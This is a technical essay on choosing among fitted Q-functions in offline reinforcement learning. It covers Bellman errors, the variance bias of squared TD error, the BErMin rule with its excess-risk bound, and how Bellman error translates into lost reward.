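# Excess-risk bounds for neural-network regression and their use in choosing value functions in reinforcement learning

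## Value functions, Bellman errors and excess risk

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and the environment returns a numerical reward and moves to a new state. Many of the field's best-known successes come from simulators, where a program can try an action as often as it needs to. In offline reinforcement learning, the program learns only from a log of past decisions and their results, such as the treatments a clinic gave and how the patients fared. This suits fields like healthcare and autonomous driving, where experiments cost too much or endanger people.

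An algorithm that learns from such a log can estimate how good each action is in each state. Different settings produce different estimates, and someone has to choose between them using only the log. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, call validation on held-out data an open problem that has hindered the use of reinforcement learning in real life. One well-founded rule for choosing requires an upper bound on the error of a regression, and in modern practice a neural network does that regression. We need a few definitions to ask precisely whether any finite-sample bound for neural networks is tight enough for this rule.

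### States, policies and Q-functions

The standard model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $r$ for each step, and the probability of each next state $s'$ given the current state $s$ and action $a$. Once $s$ and $a$ are known, earlier states and actions do not affect what comes next. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its original value. If no single reward exceeds 1, the discounted total with this $\gamma$ is at most $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$.

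A policy is a rule for picking an action in each state, possibly at random. A Q-function is any function of a state and an action that is meant to estimate the future discounted reward. The exact Q-function of a policy $\pi$ is $Q^\pi(s,a)$, the expected discounted reward from taking $a$ in $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. The optimal Q-function, $Q^*(s,a)$, is the same quantity when every later action is the best one. An agent that knew $Q^*$ could act optimally by taking the highest-valued action in every state.

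The log consists of transitions $(s, a, r, s')$, each recording a state, the action taken there, the reward and the next state. The behaviour policy, which produced these transitions, is generally not the policy we want to evaluate or deploy.

Training can quickly produce many candidates, the fitted Q-functions to choose from. In *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection*, Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues (2023) trained deep Q-networks (DQN) on logs of Atari video games. These neural networks take in the screen and output a value for each action. They ran two training configurations for 50 iterations of 640,000 gradient steps each and kept the network after every iteration. This gave 100 candidates per dataset, except for the game Pong, where they ran only one configuration. Longer training did not reliably produce a better network, since with the deeper configuration the best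 one almost always appeared before iteration 25. Architecture mattered too. On one log of the game Seaquest, a standard network scored 7,169 and a deeper one 22,573, with the other settings unchanged. Zitovsky and colleagues could compare the networks by playing the game, but a hospital with a log of treatments can't test its candidates this way.

Candidate Q-functions are nearly always available, because most offline algorithms produce one even when their main output is a policy, as *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out.

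### Why held-out error does not settle the choice

This problem hardly exists in supervised learning. For example, we can estimate a photograph classifier's error rate by counting its mistakes on $n$ labelled photographs that were not used in training. By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed error rate lies within $\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ of the true one with probability at least $1-\delta$, which Jiang and Xie (2025) describe in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* as a key and perhaps under-appreciated fact. For 10,000 photographs and 95% confidence, that is 1.4 percentage points. The bound does not depend on how the classifier works or how many parameters it has.

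For each state-action pair, the log contains a reward and a next state, but not $Q^*(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following an optimal policy, which nobody ran. We therefore can't choose among Q-functions the same way, by averaging $(Q^*(s,a) - Q(s,a))^2$ over held-out pairs and keeping the candidate with the smallest average.

The logged rewards were collected under the behaviour policy, so they must be reweighted to estimate the target policy's value. Importance sampling multiplies each trajectory's total reward by the ratio of its probability under the target policy to its probability under the behaviour policy. This ratio is a product of per-step ratios, so the variance of the estimate can grow exponentially with the number of steps. For example, if the behaviour policy chose between two actions by coin flip and the target policy is deterministic,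 a 20-step trajectory agrees with the target policy about once in a million times. Zitovsky and colleagues found an extreme case in a simulated task where the program must keep a bicycle upright. Each log held 240 episodes, non-zero rewards usually arrived only after nearly 100 steps, and importance sampling gave almost every policy an estimate of zero.

Another approach, fitted Q-evaluation, learns $Q^\pi$ for each policy from the log by repeated regression. It avoids the exponential variance but has its own architecture and learning rate to choose, so Liu and colleagues ask "who tunes their hyperparameters?" The choice affected the results on the bicycle logs, where two settings of fitted Q-evaluation picked policies with average standardized values of 0.239 and 0.878.

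### The Bellman error

What the log does allow is a check of internal consistency. The value of an action now should equal the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, on average. The Bellman backup of a Q-function is that average:

$$\mathcal{B}Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \;\middle|\; s,a \right].$$

For a fixed policy $\pi$, the backup uses the value of the action that $\pi$ takes in $s'$ instead of the maximum, and the algebra below stays the same. $Q^*$ is the only function that equals its own backup everywhere, so a natural score for a candidate $Q$ is its mean squared Bellman error (MSBE, or Bellman error for short), $\mathbb{E}[(Q - \mathcal{B}Q)^2]$. The expectation is over the distribution from which the logged state-action pairs are drawn.

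*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022) argues that the Bellman error is a poor replacement for value error, the distance between a Q-function and the true one. The classical guarantee bounds value error by the largest Bellman error over all states and actions. The MSBE is an average over only those in the log, which the behaviour policy happened to visit, so the guarantee does not cover it. Zitovsky and colleagues reply that the MSBE works when the log covers the state-action space well and at least some candidates have a low Bellman error. In their toy problem, among the candidates with high Bellman error, the one with the lowest error earned a return of 0.185, while the highest return in that group was 0.953. Once candidates with low error were added, the top choices were close to optimal. The rest of the argument therefore assumes decent coverage and at least one good candidate. The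 remaining question is whether the Bellman error can be measured at all.

### What squaring does to noise

Write $Y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ for the target that a single logged transition supplies. The obvious estimate of the Bellman error puts $Y$ in place of the backup and averages $(Q - Y)^2$ over the log. This is the squared TD error, where TD stands for temporal difference. To see what it measures, split the difference in two:

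$$Q - Y = (Q - \mathcal{B}Q) + (\mathcal{B}Q - Y).$$

Squaring gives two squares and a cross term, $2(Q - \mathcal{B}Q)(\mathcal{B}Q - Y)$. For a given state and action, $Q - \mathcal{B}Q$ is a constant and $\mathcal{B}Q - Y$ averages to zero, because the backup is by definition the mean of $Y$. The cross term vanishes, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(Q-Y)^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[(Q-\mathcal{B}Q)^2\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid s,a)\right].$$

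The squared TD error is the Bellman error plus the average conditional variance of the target $Y$. This variance depends on the candidate, because $Y$ contains the candidate's own values at the next state, so it can change the ranking. Van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, state the same identity for a fixed policy and conclude that minimizing squared TD error can fail to select the true Q-function even when it is among the candidates.

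The failure can occur even in a small game. The game starts in state S with only one action available, and a fair coin moves it to state W or state L with no reward. The next step ends the game, with a reward of 10 from W and 0 from L. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the true values are 10 at W, 0 at L, and $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$ at S. A rival candidate assigns the correct 4.5 to S but assigns 7 to W and 3 to L. Each episode adds one transition from S and one from either W or L to the log, so half of all logged transitions start in S.

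| Candidate | Values at S, W, L | Bellman error | Average variance of target | Squared TD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True Q-function | 4.5, 10, 0 | 0 | 10.125 | 10.125 |
| Rival | 4.5, 7, 3 | 4.5 | 1.62 | 6.12 |

At S, the true Q-function has a value of 4.5 and targets of 9 or 0, so its squared error is 20.25. The rival's targets are 6.3 or 2.7, and its squared error is only 3.24. The rival also has a squared error of 9 at both W and L, but the reduction at S outweighs this. So the Bellman error ranks the true function first and the squared TD error ranks it last. More data cannot help, since the table shows exact averages with no sampling error. Among candidates that keep 4.5 at S and spread W and L evenly around 5, the squared TD error is smallest at about 7.76 and 2.24, little more than half the true spread. The squared TD error is therefore biased towards candidates that understate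 the difference between good and bad luck. *Oracle Inequalities for Model Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the same bias when choosing between whole classes of models, where selecting by squared error favours classes whose regression targets have low variance.

The usual reference for this difficulty is *Residual Algorithms* (Baird, 1995). It is called the double-sampling problem after its standard solution, which is to draw two independent next states from the same state and action, form two targets $Y$ and $Y'$, and average the product $(Q-Y)(Q-Y')$. Because the noise in the two factors is independent, the average is exactly $(Q-\mathcal{B}Q)^2$. For the true Q-function at S, the product is $+20.25$ when the two coins agree and $-20.25$ when they differ, so the mean is zero, as it should be. A simulator can supply the second draw, but a log usually can't, because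 it records only one outcome per visit and a log of screens or patient histories seldom returns to exactly the same state.

If the environment is deterministic, the variance term is zero and the problem disappears. In experiments by Zitovsky and colleagues, squared TD error did well on the bicycle task, which had little noise, and much worse on a noisy simulated mobile-health trial.

### The backup as a regression

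Fitted Q-iteration, the prototype of DQN, can train Q-functions by minimizing squared differences from noisy targets because each round computes its targets from the previous round's Q-function and keeps them fixed during the fit. The variance of the targets is then the same for every function that the fit might return, so it does not affect which one is chosen. The variance becomes a problem only when each Q-function being compared has its own targets.

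Ordinary regression offers a way around double sampling. For a fixed candidate $Q_m$, we compute the target $Y$ for every logged transition and train a separate model $f$ to predict $Y$ from $(s,a)$. The function that minimizes expected squared error is the conditional mean of $Y$ given $(s,a)$, which is the backup $\mathcal{B}Q_m$, so we call the fitted model $\hat f$ the backup regressor. The average of $(Q_m - \hat f)^2$ over held-out pairs then estimates the Bellman error. This average uses no sampled next states, so the variance of the target no longer enters it directly. Supervised Bellman Validation, proposed by Zitovsky and colleagues, does this with carefully tuned regressors. It requires one regression per candidate, and van der Laan and colleagues object that this can be computationally prohibitive and adds another tuning problem.

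The noise is smaller now, but some of it remains in $\hat f$. Suppose the log contains 100 visits to S and the regressor averages the targets there. For the true Q-function, this average has a standard error of 0.45, so the estimated squared Bellman error at S is about 0.20 instead of 0. The rival's is about 0.03. Both estimates are about a hundred times smaller than the earlier 20.25 and 3.24, but the true function is still penalized more. A bound would have to control this remaining noise, which is easy to calculate for three states and a table of averages but not for a deep network reading Atari screens.

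### Risk, noise floor, excess risk and generalization gap

Four quantities describe how well a backup regressor does, and theorems about one often look like theorems about another. The risk of $\hat f$ is its expected squared prediction error on new data, including noise, $\mathbb{E}[(Y-\hat f)^2]$. The noise floor is the risk of the best possible predictor, which equals the average conditional variance $\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid s,a)]$. The excess risk is the risk minus the noise floor. By the same algebra as before, with $\hat f$ in place of $Q$, it equals $\mathbb{E}[(\hat f - \mathcal{B}Q_m)^2]$, the mean squared distance between the regressor and the true backup. The generalization gap is the risk minus the average error on the training data, so it does not compare the regressor with the best possible predictor.

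Take two networks fitted to the same targets, with invented numbers:

| Network | Training error | Risk | Noise floor | Generalization gap | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Small | 1.19 | 1.20 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

The small network has almost no generalization gap, but its mean squared distance from the backup is five times larger. A theorem that bounds its generalization gap by 0.01 would be correct but useless for estimating a Bellman error.

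Held-out data give an accurate estimate of the risk, by the same kind of argument as for the photographs. They also show that the large network is better, because both networks have the same noise floor, so the 0.20 difference in risk is also the difference in excess risk. Jiang and Xie point out that in supervised regression generally, minimizing the risk also minimizes the excess risk, even when the excess risk cannot be estimated. Tuning a backup regressor on held-out error is therefore sound. But the noise floor cannot be determined from held-out error alone. With only a measured risk of 1.00, we can conclude that the excess risk is between 0 and 1.00, but not that it is 0.05, its actual value here.

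By the triangle inequality, the root-mean-square Bellman error of $Q_m$ differs from the root-mean-square distance between $Q_m$ and $\hat f$ by at most the square root of the excess risk of $\hat f$. For example, if the measured distance is 0.30 and the excess risk is 0.05, the Bellman error lies between about 0.08 and 0.52. If we know only that the excess risk is at most 1.00, the Bellman error could be anywhere from 0 to 1.30, and we may well be unable to tell a good candidate from a bad one.

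### The claim to test

Farahmand and Szepesvári's BErMin rule accounts for this uncertainty by adding to each candidate's estimated Bellman error an upper bound on the excess risk of its backup regressor. The rule has strong finite-sample guarantees, but Zitovsky and colleagues knew of no successful application to deep reinforcement learning benchmarks such as Atari, which they attributed partly to the bound. They explained that the risk is easy to bound with a held-out set, but the excess risk depends on the unknown backup. They found that the finite-sample bounds in the literature did not apply to their setting because of assumptions about the dependence between observations, the network architecture and the kind of function the backup is. Most of the bounds were also "likely far too loose to be useful for our observed sample size", even though each Atari dataset had 10 million transitions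 for training and 2.5 million for validation.

This opinion comes from people who had built such a regressor and would have had a use for the bound, but it is a remark in a 2023 appendix with no calculation behind it. Either half of the opinion could be wrong on its own, since a bound may fit the setting and still exceed the range of the targets, or be small only because it assumes independent transitions and a very smooth backup.

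## The selection rule that needs an excess-risk bound

A standard way to choose from a long list of models in supervised learning is to estimate each model's error on held-out data, add a small penalty that grows along the list, and keep the model with the lowest total. Farahmand (2011), in *Regularization in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this method would work for Q-functions given an unbiased estimate of each candidate's Bellman error, but knew of no way to get one from a finite log. BErMin, which Farahmand developed with Csaba Szepesvári, uses an upper bound on the Bellman error instead.

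### The algorithm

BErMin needs three separate sets of transitions, which we can get by splitting the log.

1. Train the candidates $Q_1, \dots, Q_M$ on the first set.
2. For each candidate $Q_m$, compute the targets on the second set and fit a backup regressor $\hat f_m$ to them. Also obtain a number $b_m$ that is, with high probability, at least as large as the excess risk of $\hat f_m$.
3. On the third set, average $(Q_m - \hat f_m)^2$. This average is the candidate's held-out score, $e_m$.
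4. Choose the candidate with the smallest total, $e_m/(1-a)^2 + b_m$, where $a$ is a tuning parameter between 0 and 1.

For the final guarantee to hold with probability $1-\delta$, each bound $b_m$ may fail with probability at most $\delta/(2M)$. The probability that any of the $M$ bounds fails is then at most $\delta/2$, and the remaining $\delta/2$ covers the chance that the held-out averages are too far from their expected values.

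The theory treats the candidates as fixed functions, which is valid only if the second and third sets are independent of the data used to produce the candidates. Keeping the data separate can make the backup regressor less accurate. On the game Seaquest, Zitovsky and colleagues found that a regressor trained on a separate set of half the size had a higher validation error.

Step 2 can use any regression method. Farahmand suggests reusing the algorithm that trained the candidates, with the discount factor set to zero and the targets entered as rewards. A zero discount factor removes future rewards from the calculation, so the algorithm does ordinary regression on the targets.

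### Why the rule adds b

Without $b_m$, the rule would treat every regressor as equally accurate. Farahmand warns about pairing a regressor biased towards zero with a candidate whose values are also close to zero. For example, if a candidate equals 0 everywhere, its backup is just the expected reward. If the reward is always 1 for 4% of the logged state-action pairs and always 0 for the rest, the candidate's Bellman error is 0.04. But a regressor regularized so heavily that it predicts 0 everywhere would give this candidate a perfect score of 0. That regressor's excess risk is also 0.04, so any valid $b_m$ is at least 0.04, which removes the candidate's unfair advantage. Such a candidate can easily turn up in practice, as when Zitovsky and colleagues included the zero function among their candidates for the bicycle task, where non-zero rewards are rare.

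The general argument uses the inequality $(x+y)^2 \le 2x^2 + 2y^2$. Ignore for now the sampling error in $e_m$ and set $a$ to 0. Splitting $Q_m - \mathcal{B}Q_m$ into $Q_m - \hat f_m$ and $\hat f_m - \mathcal{B}Q_m$ gives

$$\mathrm{MSBE}(Q_m) \le 2(e_m + b_m).$$

So a candidate with a large Bellman error can't get a small total, however badly its regression went. The regression can also err in the other direction and make a good candidate look bad, but the same inequality limits this too, because $e_m \le 2\,\mathrm{MSBE}(Q_m) + 2b_m$. Now let $\hat m$ be the candidate that the rule selects and $m$ any other candidate. Then

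$$\mathrm{MSBE}(Q_{\hat m}) \le 2(e_{\hat m} + b_{\hat m}) \le 2(e_m + b_m) \le 4\,\mathrm{MSBE}(Q_m) + 6b_m.$$

The middle step holds because $\hat m$ has the lowest total. Since $m$ can be the best candidate on the list, the selected candidate's Bellman error is at most a constant times the best candidate's, plus a multiple of $b$. This guarantee is called an oracle inequality because it compares our choice with an oracle's, made knowing the true Bellman errors.

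### The oracle inequality with its constants

The full theorem accounts for sampling error. For a finite list of $M$ candidates, it states that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathrm{MSBE}(Q_{\hat m}) \le \frac{4(1+a)}{(1-a)^2} \min_m \left[\,2\,\mathrm{MSBE}(Q_m) + 3b_m\right] + \frac{96\,B^2\tau(1+a)}{(1-a)^2\,a\,n}\,\ln\frac{4M}{\delta}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of transitions in the third set, and $\tau$ is 1 if they are independent. All candidates, regressors and backups must lie between $-B$ and $B$. If no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$ in absolute value, we can take $B = r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ and clip any function that leaves this range. The theorem also holds for the backup of a fixed policy. Zitovsky and colleagues restate it with the same first term and simplify the last term to $O(n^{-1}\log(\delta^{-1}))$.

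With $a$ near 0, the first term is $8\,\mathrm{MSBE} + 12b$. If the best candidate has a Bellman error of 0.01 and its $b$ is also 0.01, the term is $8(0.01) + 12(0.01) = 0.20$. The theorem therefore does not rule out selecting a candidate whose Bellman error is twenty times the best available. The term would still be 0.08 with a perfect regressor ($b = 0$), and it would rise to 1.28 with $b = 0.10$.

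These constants are twice those of the short derivation above, which gives 0.10 for the same example, because Farahmand bounds the distance $\mathbb{E}[(Q_{\hat m}-\hat f_{\hat m})^2]$ and the excess risk separately, each by a multiple of a quantity that already contains both. Bounding their sum in one step would halve every constant in the theorem, including the 96. However, a bound that is a hundred times too large would still be much too large after halving.

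The parameter $a$ sets the tradeoff between two allowances for sampling error: inflating the held-out score and adding a remainder. The score is an average of squares, each at most $4B^2$, so if its true mean is $\mu$ and the data are independent, its standard deviation is at most $\sqrt{4B^2\mu/n}$. This is never more than $a\mu + B^2/(an)$. Inflating the score slightly covers the first term, and the second shrinks like $1/n$ instead of the usual $1/\sqrt{n}$. A smaller $a$ means less inflation but a larger remainder.

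In practice, the size of the last term depends mainly on $B$. With the 2.5 million validation transitions and 100 candidates of the Atari experiments, $\delta = 0.05$ and $a = 0.1$, the last term is about $0.0047B^2$ if the transitions are treated as independent. If all values lie between $-1$ and 1, that is 0.0047, and choosing $a$ near 0.025 can lower the guarantee in the example above to about 0.23. Farahmand suggests that letting $a$ shrink like $1/\sqrt n$ might be best when the other errors converge slowly, but $a = 1/\sqrt n$ would make the last term 0.55 here.

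With rewards of up to 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, however, $B$ is 100 and the last term at $a = 0.1$ is 47. A candidate that typically differs from its backup by 1, on a scale that runs to 100, has a Bellman error of only 1. The last term alone makes the guarantee loose for such a candidate, even before accounting for any neural network.

### Dependent data and long lists of candidates

Consecutive transitions in a trajectory resemble each other, so they carry less information than the same number of independent ones. The theorem accounts for this with the forgetting time $\tau$, which measures how long the current state continues to influence later ones. It is finite under a mixing condition: the influence of the starting state must fade uniformly fast over all starting states. The last term depends on $n$ and $\tau$ only through the ratio $n/\tau$, which acts as an effective sample size. With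 $\tau = 100$, the 0.0047 above becomes 0.47.

Farahmand knew of no rigorous way to estimate quantities like the forgetting time $\tau$ from data in general. One workaround is to replace $\tau$ with a guess that grows slowly with $n$, such as a multiple of $\ln n$. The guarantee holds once the guess exceeds the true $\tau$, but a user can't tell whether it does. For a short list of candidates, comparing scores doesn't require $\tau$, so not knowing it affects only the guarantee we can give for the result. The theorem's $\tau$ accounts only for dependence within the third set, so the bound $b$ has to allow separately for dependence among the transitions used to train the regressor.

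The list may also be infinite, as when a program keeps training new candidates until its computing budget runs out. With enough candidates, one of them will get a low score by luck. BErMin therefore adds to the $k$-th candidate's total a penalty

$$C_k = \frac{32B^2\tau(1+a)}{(1-a)^2\,a\,n}\,\ln k,$$

and requires its $b_k$ to hold with the stricter failure probability $3\delta/(\pi^2k^2)$. These probabilities add up to $\delta/2$ over the whole infinite list. The user has to fix the order of the list in advance, with the more plausible candidates first. The penalty is mild. With $B = 1$ and the other numbers as before, the hundredth candidate pays 0.0008 and the millionth 0.0024. In the guarantee, $2C_k$ joins the terms inside the minimum and a constant replaces $M$ in the logarithm. The number of candidates is therefore a minor concern for BErMin compared with the size of $b$.

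### Where b was supposed to come from

The theorem takes $b$ as an input. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) states in its summary of BErMin that the bound "is assumed to be given". However, Farahmand gives one way to compute the bound, in an appendix, for the case where the true backup belongs to one of a sequence of function classes, such as polynomials of increasing degree.

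The procedure starts from a known bound for each class, the sum of an approximation error and an estimation error. The approximation error reflects how far the backup is from the nearest function in the class, so we can't compute it, but it is zero if the class contains the backup. The estimation error comes from finite data, and we can compute it. The procedure fits one regressor per class on half of the data and uses the other half to select a class by held-out error. It then returns the selected class's estimation error as $b$, without the approximation error.

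This is correct if the selected class contains the backup. Farahmand proves that $b$ is valid with high probability once the sample is large enough, but how large depends on the unknown backup. With less data, the procedure may select a class that is too simple and return a $b$ that is too small. For example, $b$ was meant to guard against regressors like the one that predicted 0 everywhere, which had an excess risk of 0.04. But a class of nearly constant functions has a tiny estimation error, so $b$ could be close to 0 for that regressor. Farahmand acknowledges that the bound is "asymptotic in nature" and lists improving it as an open problem.

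This procedure still needs a computable estimation error for each class, which is the original difficulty with deep networks. Zitovsky and colleagues note that the original work never evaluated BErMin's empirical performance, and they knew of no successful use of it on deep reinforcement learning benchmarks. Their method keeps the regression and the held-out score but drops $b$.

### What a loose bound does to the choice

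A loose bound weakens the guarantee, and it leaves the choice of candidate unchanged only if it is equally loose for every candidate. Suppose three candidates have held-out scores of 0.020, 0.035 and 0.060, all values and backups lie between 0 and 1, and $a$ is close enough to 0 to ignore.

| Candidate | Held-out score | Total with equal $b$ of 0.50 | Unequal $b$ | Total with unequal $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
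| A | 0.020 | 0.520 | 0.50 | 0.520 |
| B | 0.035 | 0.535 | 0.30 | 0.335 |
| C | 0.060 | 0.560 | 0.05 | 0.110 |

With $b = 0.50$ for all three, the rule selects A, as it would without any bound. The theorem's upper limit on the Bellman error is then at least 6, although no Bellman error can exceed 1 when all values lie between 0 and 1. Such a bound is called vacuous because it is no better than what we know without data. Applying the triangle inequality directly to A's score and bound gives a limit of 0.72, which is only a little better than what we know without data.

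The bounds could be unequal because their formula is proportional to the squared range of the targets, as the last term of the theorem is proportional to $B^2$. C's targets would then span a range about a third as wide as A's. With these bounds, the rule selects C by a wide margin, even though C has the worst score. C's bound also looks informative, since it limits C's Bellman error to at most $2 \times (0.060 + 0.05) = 0.22$.

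But suppose each of the three regressors actually has an excess risk of only 0.002. By the triangle inequality, A's Bellman error is then at most 0.035 and C's is at least 0.040, so BErMin selects C even though it is worse than A. Every $b$ is valid and the theorem holds, but the choice depends more on how loose the bounds are than on how good the candidates are.

A bound that scales with the range of the targets can therefore introduce a bias similar to that of the squared TD error, favouring candidates whose targets vary little. Unlike with the squared TD error, more data eventually helps. If the scores stay the same, all three bounds must shrink by a factor of about 13 before the rule selects A. That takes about 13 times as much data if the bounds fall like $1/n$, but about 180 times as much if they fall like $1/\sqrt{n}$.

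### Three tests for a bound

To be useful in BErMin, a bound must be computable, and it should be smaller than both the best candidate's Bellman error and the gaps between the candidates.

A formula for $b$ cannot be computed if it includes the smoothness of the true backup, a forgetting time that nobody has measured, or a minimum sample size that depends on the answer. The difficulty comes from having only logged data. As Jiang and Xie point out, double sampling would also estimate the excess risk, with $\hat f$ in place of $Q_m$. But anyone who can draw a second next state can use it to estimate the Bellman error directly and does not need $b$.

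The usefulness of the guarantee depends on how large $b$ is relative to the best candidate's Bellman error. In the theorem, $b$ has one and a half times the weight of the Bellman error. If the two are equal, the guarantee is 20 times the best Bellman error, and if $b$ is ten times as large, it is 128 times. Farahmand writes that $b$ should be comparable to the Bellman error if BErMin is to compete with an oracle. Another theorem in the thesis shows that BErMin can do nearly as well as someone who knew in advance which function class suits the problem, but it assumes a bound that is tight up to a constant factor.

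If every $b$ is smaller than the smallest gap between the candidates' scores, adding the bounds cannot reverse the ranking, because two non-negative numbers below the gap differ by less than the gap. In the example the smallest gap is 0.015, so even C's bound of 0.05 is too large. Proving that the ranking by score is correct requires a much tighter bound. The triangle inequality establishes that A has a lower Bellman error than B only if a common bound on their two excess risks is below $(\sqrt{0.035} - \sqrt{0.020})^2/4$, or about 0.0005.

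## How small the error must be to choose a good policy

BErMin's guarantee limits the chosen candidate's Bellman error, but a clinic that deploys the candidate cares about lost reward, $J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_Q)$. Here $J$ is a policy's expected discounted return, $\pi^*$ is an optimal policy, and $\pi_Q$ is the candidate's greedy policy, which takes the highest-valued action in each state. A small Bellman error can lead to a large loss because errors add up over many steps and the greedy policy may often visit states that are rare in the log.

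### From Bellman error to lost reward

The calculation is simplest when the error is small everywhere. Suppose $Q$ differs from its backup by at most $e$ at every state-action pair, and let $D$ be the largest distance between $Q$ and $Q^*$. Since $Q^*$ equals its own backup,

$$Q - Q^* = (Q - \mathcal{B}Q) + (\mathcal{B}Q - \mathcal{B}Q^*).$$

The first difference is at most $e$. The second is at most $\gamma D$, because a backup multiplies the next state's values by $\gamma$, and neither averaging nor taking a maximum can enlarge the distance between two functions. So $D \le e + \gamma D$, which gives $D \le e/(1-\gamma)$. The greedy policy picks a worse action only if the errors in two values hide the difference between them, so each decision costs at most $2D$. Adding up these costs with discounting gives

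$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_Q) \le \frac{2e}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

This is Proposition B.4 of Zitovsky and colleagues, who split $e$ into the distance from $Q$ to the backup regressor and the regressor's own error. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, no policy can have a discounted return above 100. The bound guarantees a loss of at most 10 only if $e$ is at most 0.0005.

A log only allows us to estimate an average error, not the largest one. Proposition 4.1 therefore uses the root Bellman error, the square root of the MSBE, and assumes that every state-action pair has a probability of at least $\psi$ in the log's distribution. Let $\varepsilon$ be an upper limit on the root Bellman error, made up of the estimate and its possible error. Then

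$$\|Q - Q^*\| \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\psi}\,(1-\gamma)}, \qquad J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_Q) \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{\psi\,(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\|Q - Q^*\|$ is the root-mean-square value error over the log's distribution.

The proof follows the same two steps but must also account for where the errors occur. After $t$ steps under another policy, the visited pairs no longer follow the log's distribution. But no distribution can make a pair more than $1/\psi$ times as likely as it is in the log, so the root-mean-square error grows by a factor of at most $1/\sqrt{\psi}$. Summing over time with weights $\gamma^t$ gives the bound on value error. Going from value error to lost reward changes the distribution again and multiplies the bound by another $1/\sqrt{\psi}$, another $1/(1-\gamma)$ and the factor of 2.

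With $\psi = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, these factors multiply the root Bellman error by 20 million. To guarantee a loss of at most 10 out of 100, the root Bellman error must then be at most $5 \times 10^{-7}$, which is an MSBE of $2.5 \times 10^{-13}$. This problem is tiny, since at most 1,000 pairs can each have a probability of 0.001. If all 1,000 are equally common and the targets have a variance of 1, a table of averages over $n$ transitions has an excess risk of about $1000/n$, so reaching $2.5 \times 10^{-13}$ would take about $4 \times 10^{15}$ transitions. An Atari game has far more than 1,000 possible screens, so its $\psi$ is much smaller.

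### How much of this is pessimism

Most of the factor of 20 million comes from the method of proof. Jiang and Xie describe a more direct argument that skips the value error. The return that $Q$ predicts for its greedy policy differs from the actual return by the discounted sum of Bellman errors along the way. The greedy policy has the highest predicted return of all policies. It can therefore be worse than $\pi^*$ only if it earns less than predicted or $\pi^*$ earns more than predicted. This gives

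$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_Q) \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{B}Q - Q] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_Q}[Q - \mathcal{B}Q]\Big),$$

where each expectation is over the pairs that the policy visits, with later visits discounted. Let $C$ be a number such that neither policy visits any pair more than $C$ times as often as the log does. The loss is then at most $2\sqrt{C}/(1-\gamma)$ times the root Bellman error. Since $C$ is never more than $1/\psi$, this saves a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ and a factor of $1/\sqrt{\psi}$.

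The table gives the largest errors that still guarantee a loss of at most 10 out of 100 with $\gamma = 0.99$.

| Argument | Coverage | Root Bellman error | Bellman error (MSBE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 4.1 | $\psi = 0.001$ | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{-13}$ |
| Direct | $C = 1000$ | 0.0016 | $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Direct | $C = 10$ | 0.016 | 0.00025 |
| Direct | $C = 1$ | 0.05 | 0.0025 |

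With the same coverage, the root Bellman error can be about 3,000 times larger under the direct argument, so the table of averages would need 400 million transitions.

We can't relax the requirement much further without more assumptions. Suppose one action in the starting state leads to state X, which gives a reward of 0.50 at every step forever, and the other leads to state Y, which gives 0.40. The true values of X and Y are 50 and 40. A candidate that assigns X a value just below 45 and Y a value just above 45 chooses Y and loses 9.9. But its Bellman error at X is only $45 - (0.50 + 0.99 \times 45) = -0.05$, and at Y it is $+0.05$. If X and Y each make up 0.1% of the log and the candidate equals its backup everywhere else, its MSBE is $5 \times 10^{-6}$, only twice the limit in the table for $C = 1000$.

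At this discount factor, BErMin's guarantee is too weak to ensure that the error is below even the most lenient limit in the table, 0.0025. With 2.5 million validation transitions, the guarantee's sampling term alone was 47, nearly 19,000 times that limit.

Most candidates do better than the worst case in the example, where all of the error lies in two states that are rare in the log but where the policies spend nearly all their time, and has signs that lead to the wrong choice. A greedy policy that behaves much like the policy that generated the log has a $C$ close to 1, and errors of opposite signs can cancel along a trajectory. For example, adding 10 to every value of $Q^*$ gives a candidate with a Bellman error of 0.1 everywhere and an MSBE of 0.01, above every limit in the table. Its greedy policy is still optimal, and the two expectations in the direct argument cancel exactly. Jiang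 and Xie note that replacing such signed averages with root-mean-square errors can make the bound surprisingly loose.

### Bellman errors and returns in a toy problem

Zitovsky and colleagues compared Bellman errors with actual returns in a simulated problem with four continuous state variables and two actions. The reward is the next value of the first variable, which one action pushes up and the other pushes down. The other three variables don't affect the reward. Pushing up is always best, and $Q^*$ is linear.

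They produced 29 candidates by running fitted Q-iteration with polynomials on a small log of random behaviour (25 trajectories of 25 steps) and added $Q^*$ as the thirtieth. They then approximated each candidate's Bellman error using thousands of additional simulated trajectories, which almost eliminated the error that estimating it from the small log would have introduced. They counted a Bellman error as high if it was larger than that of the zero function.

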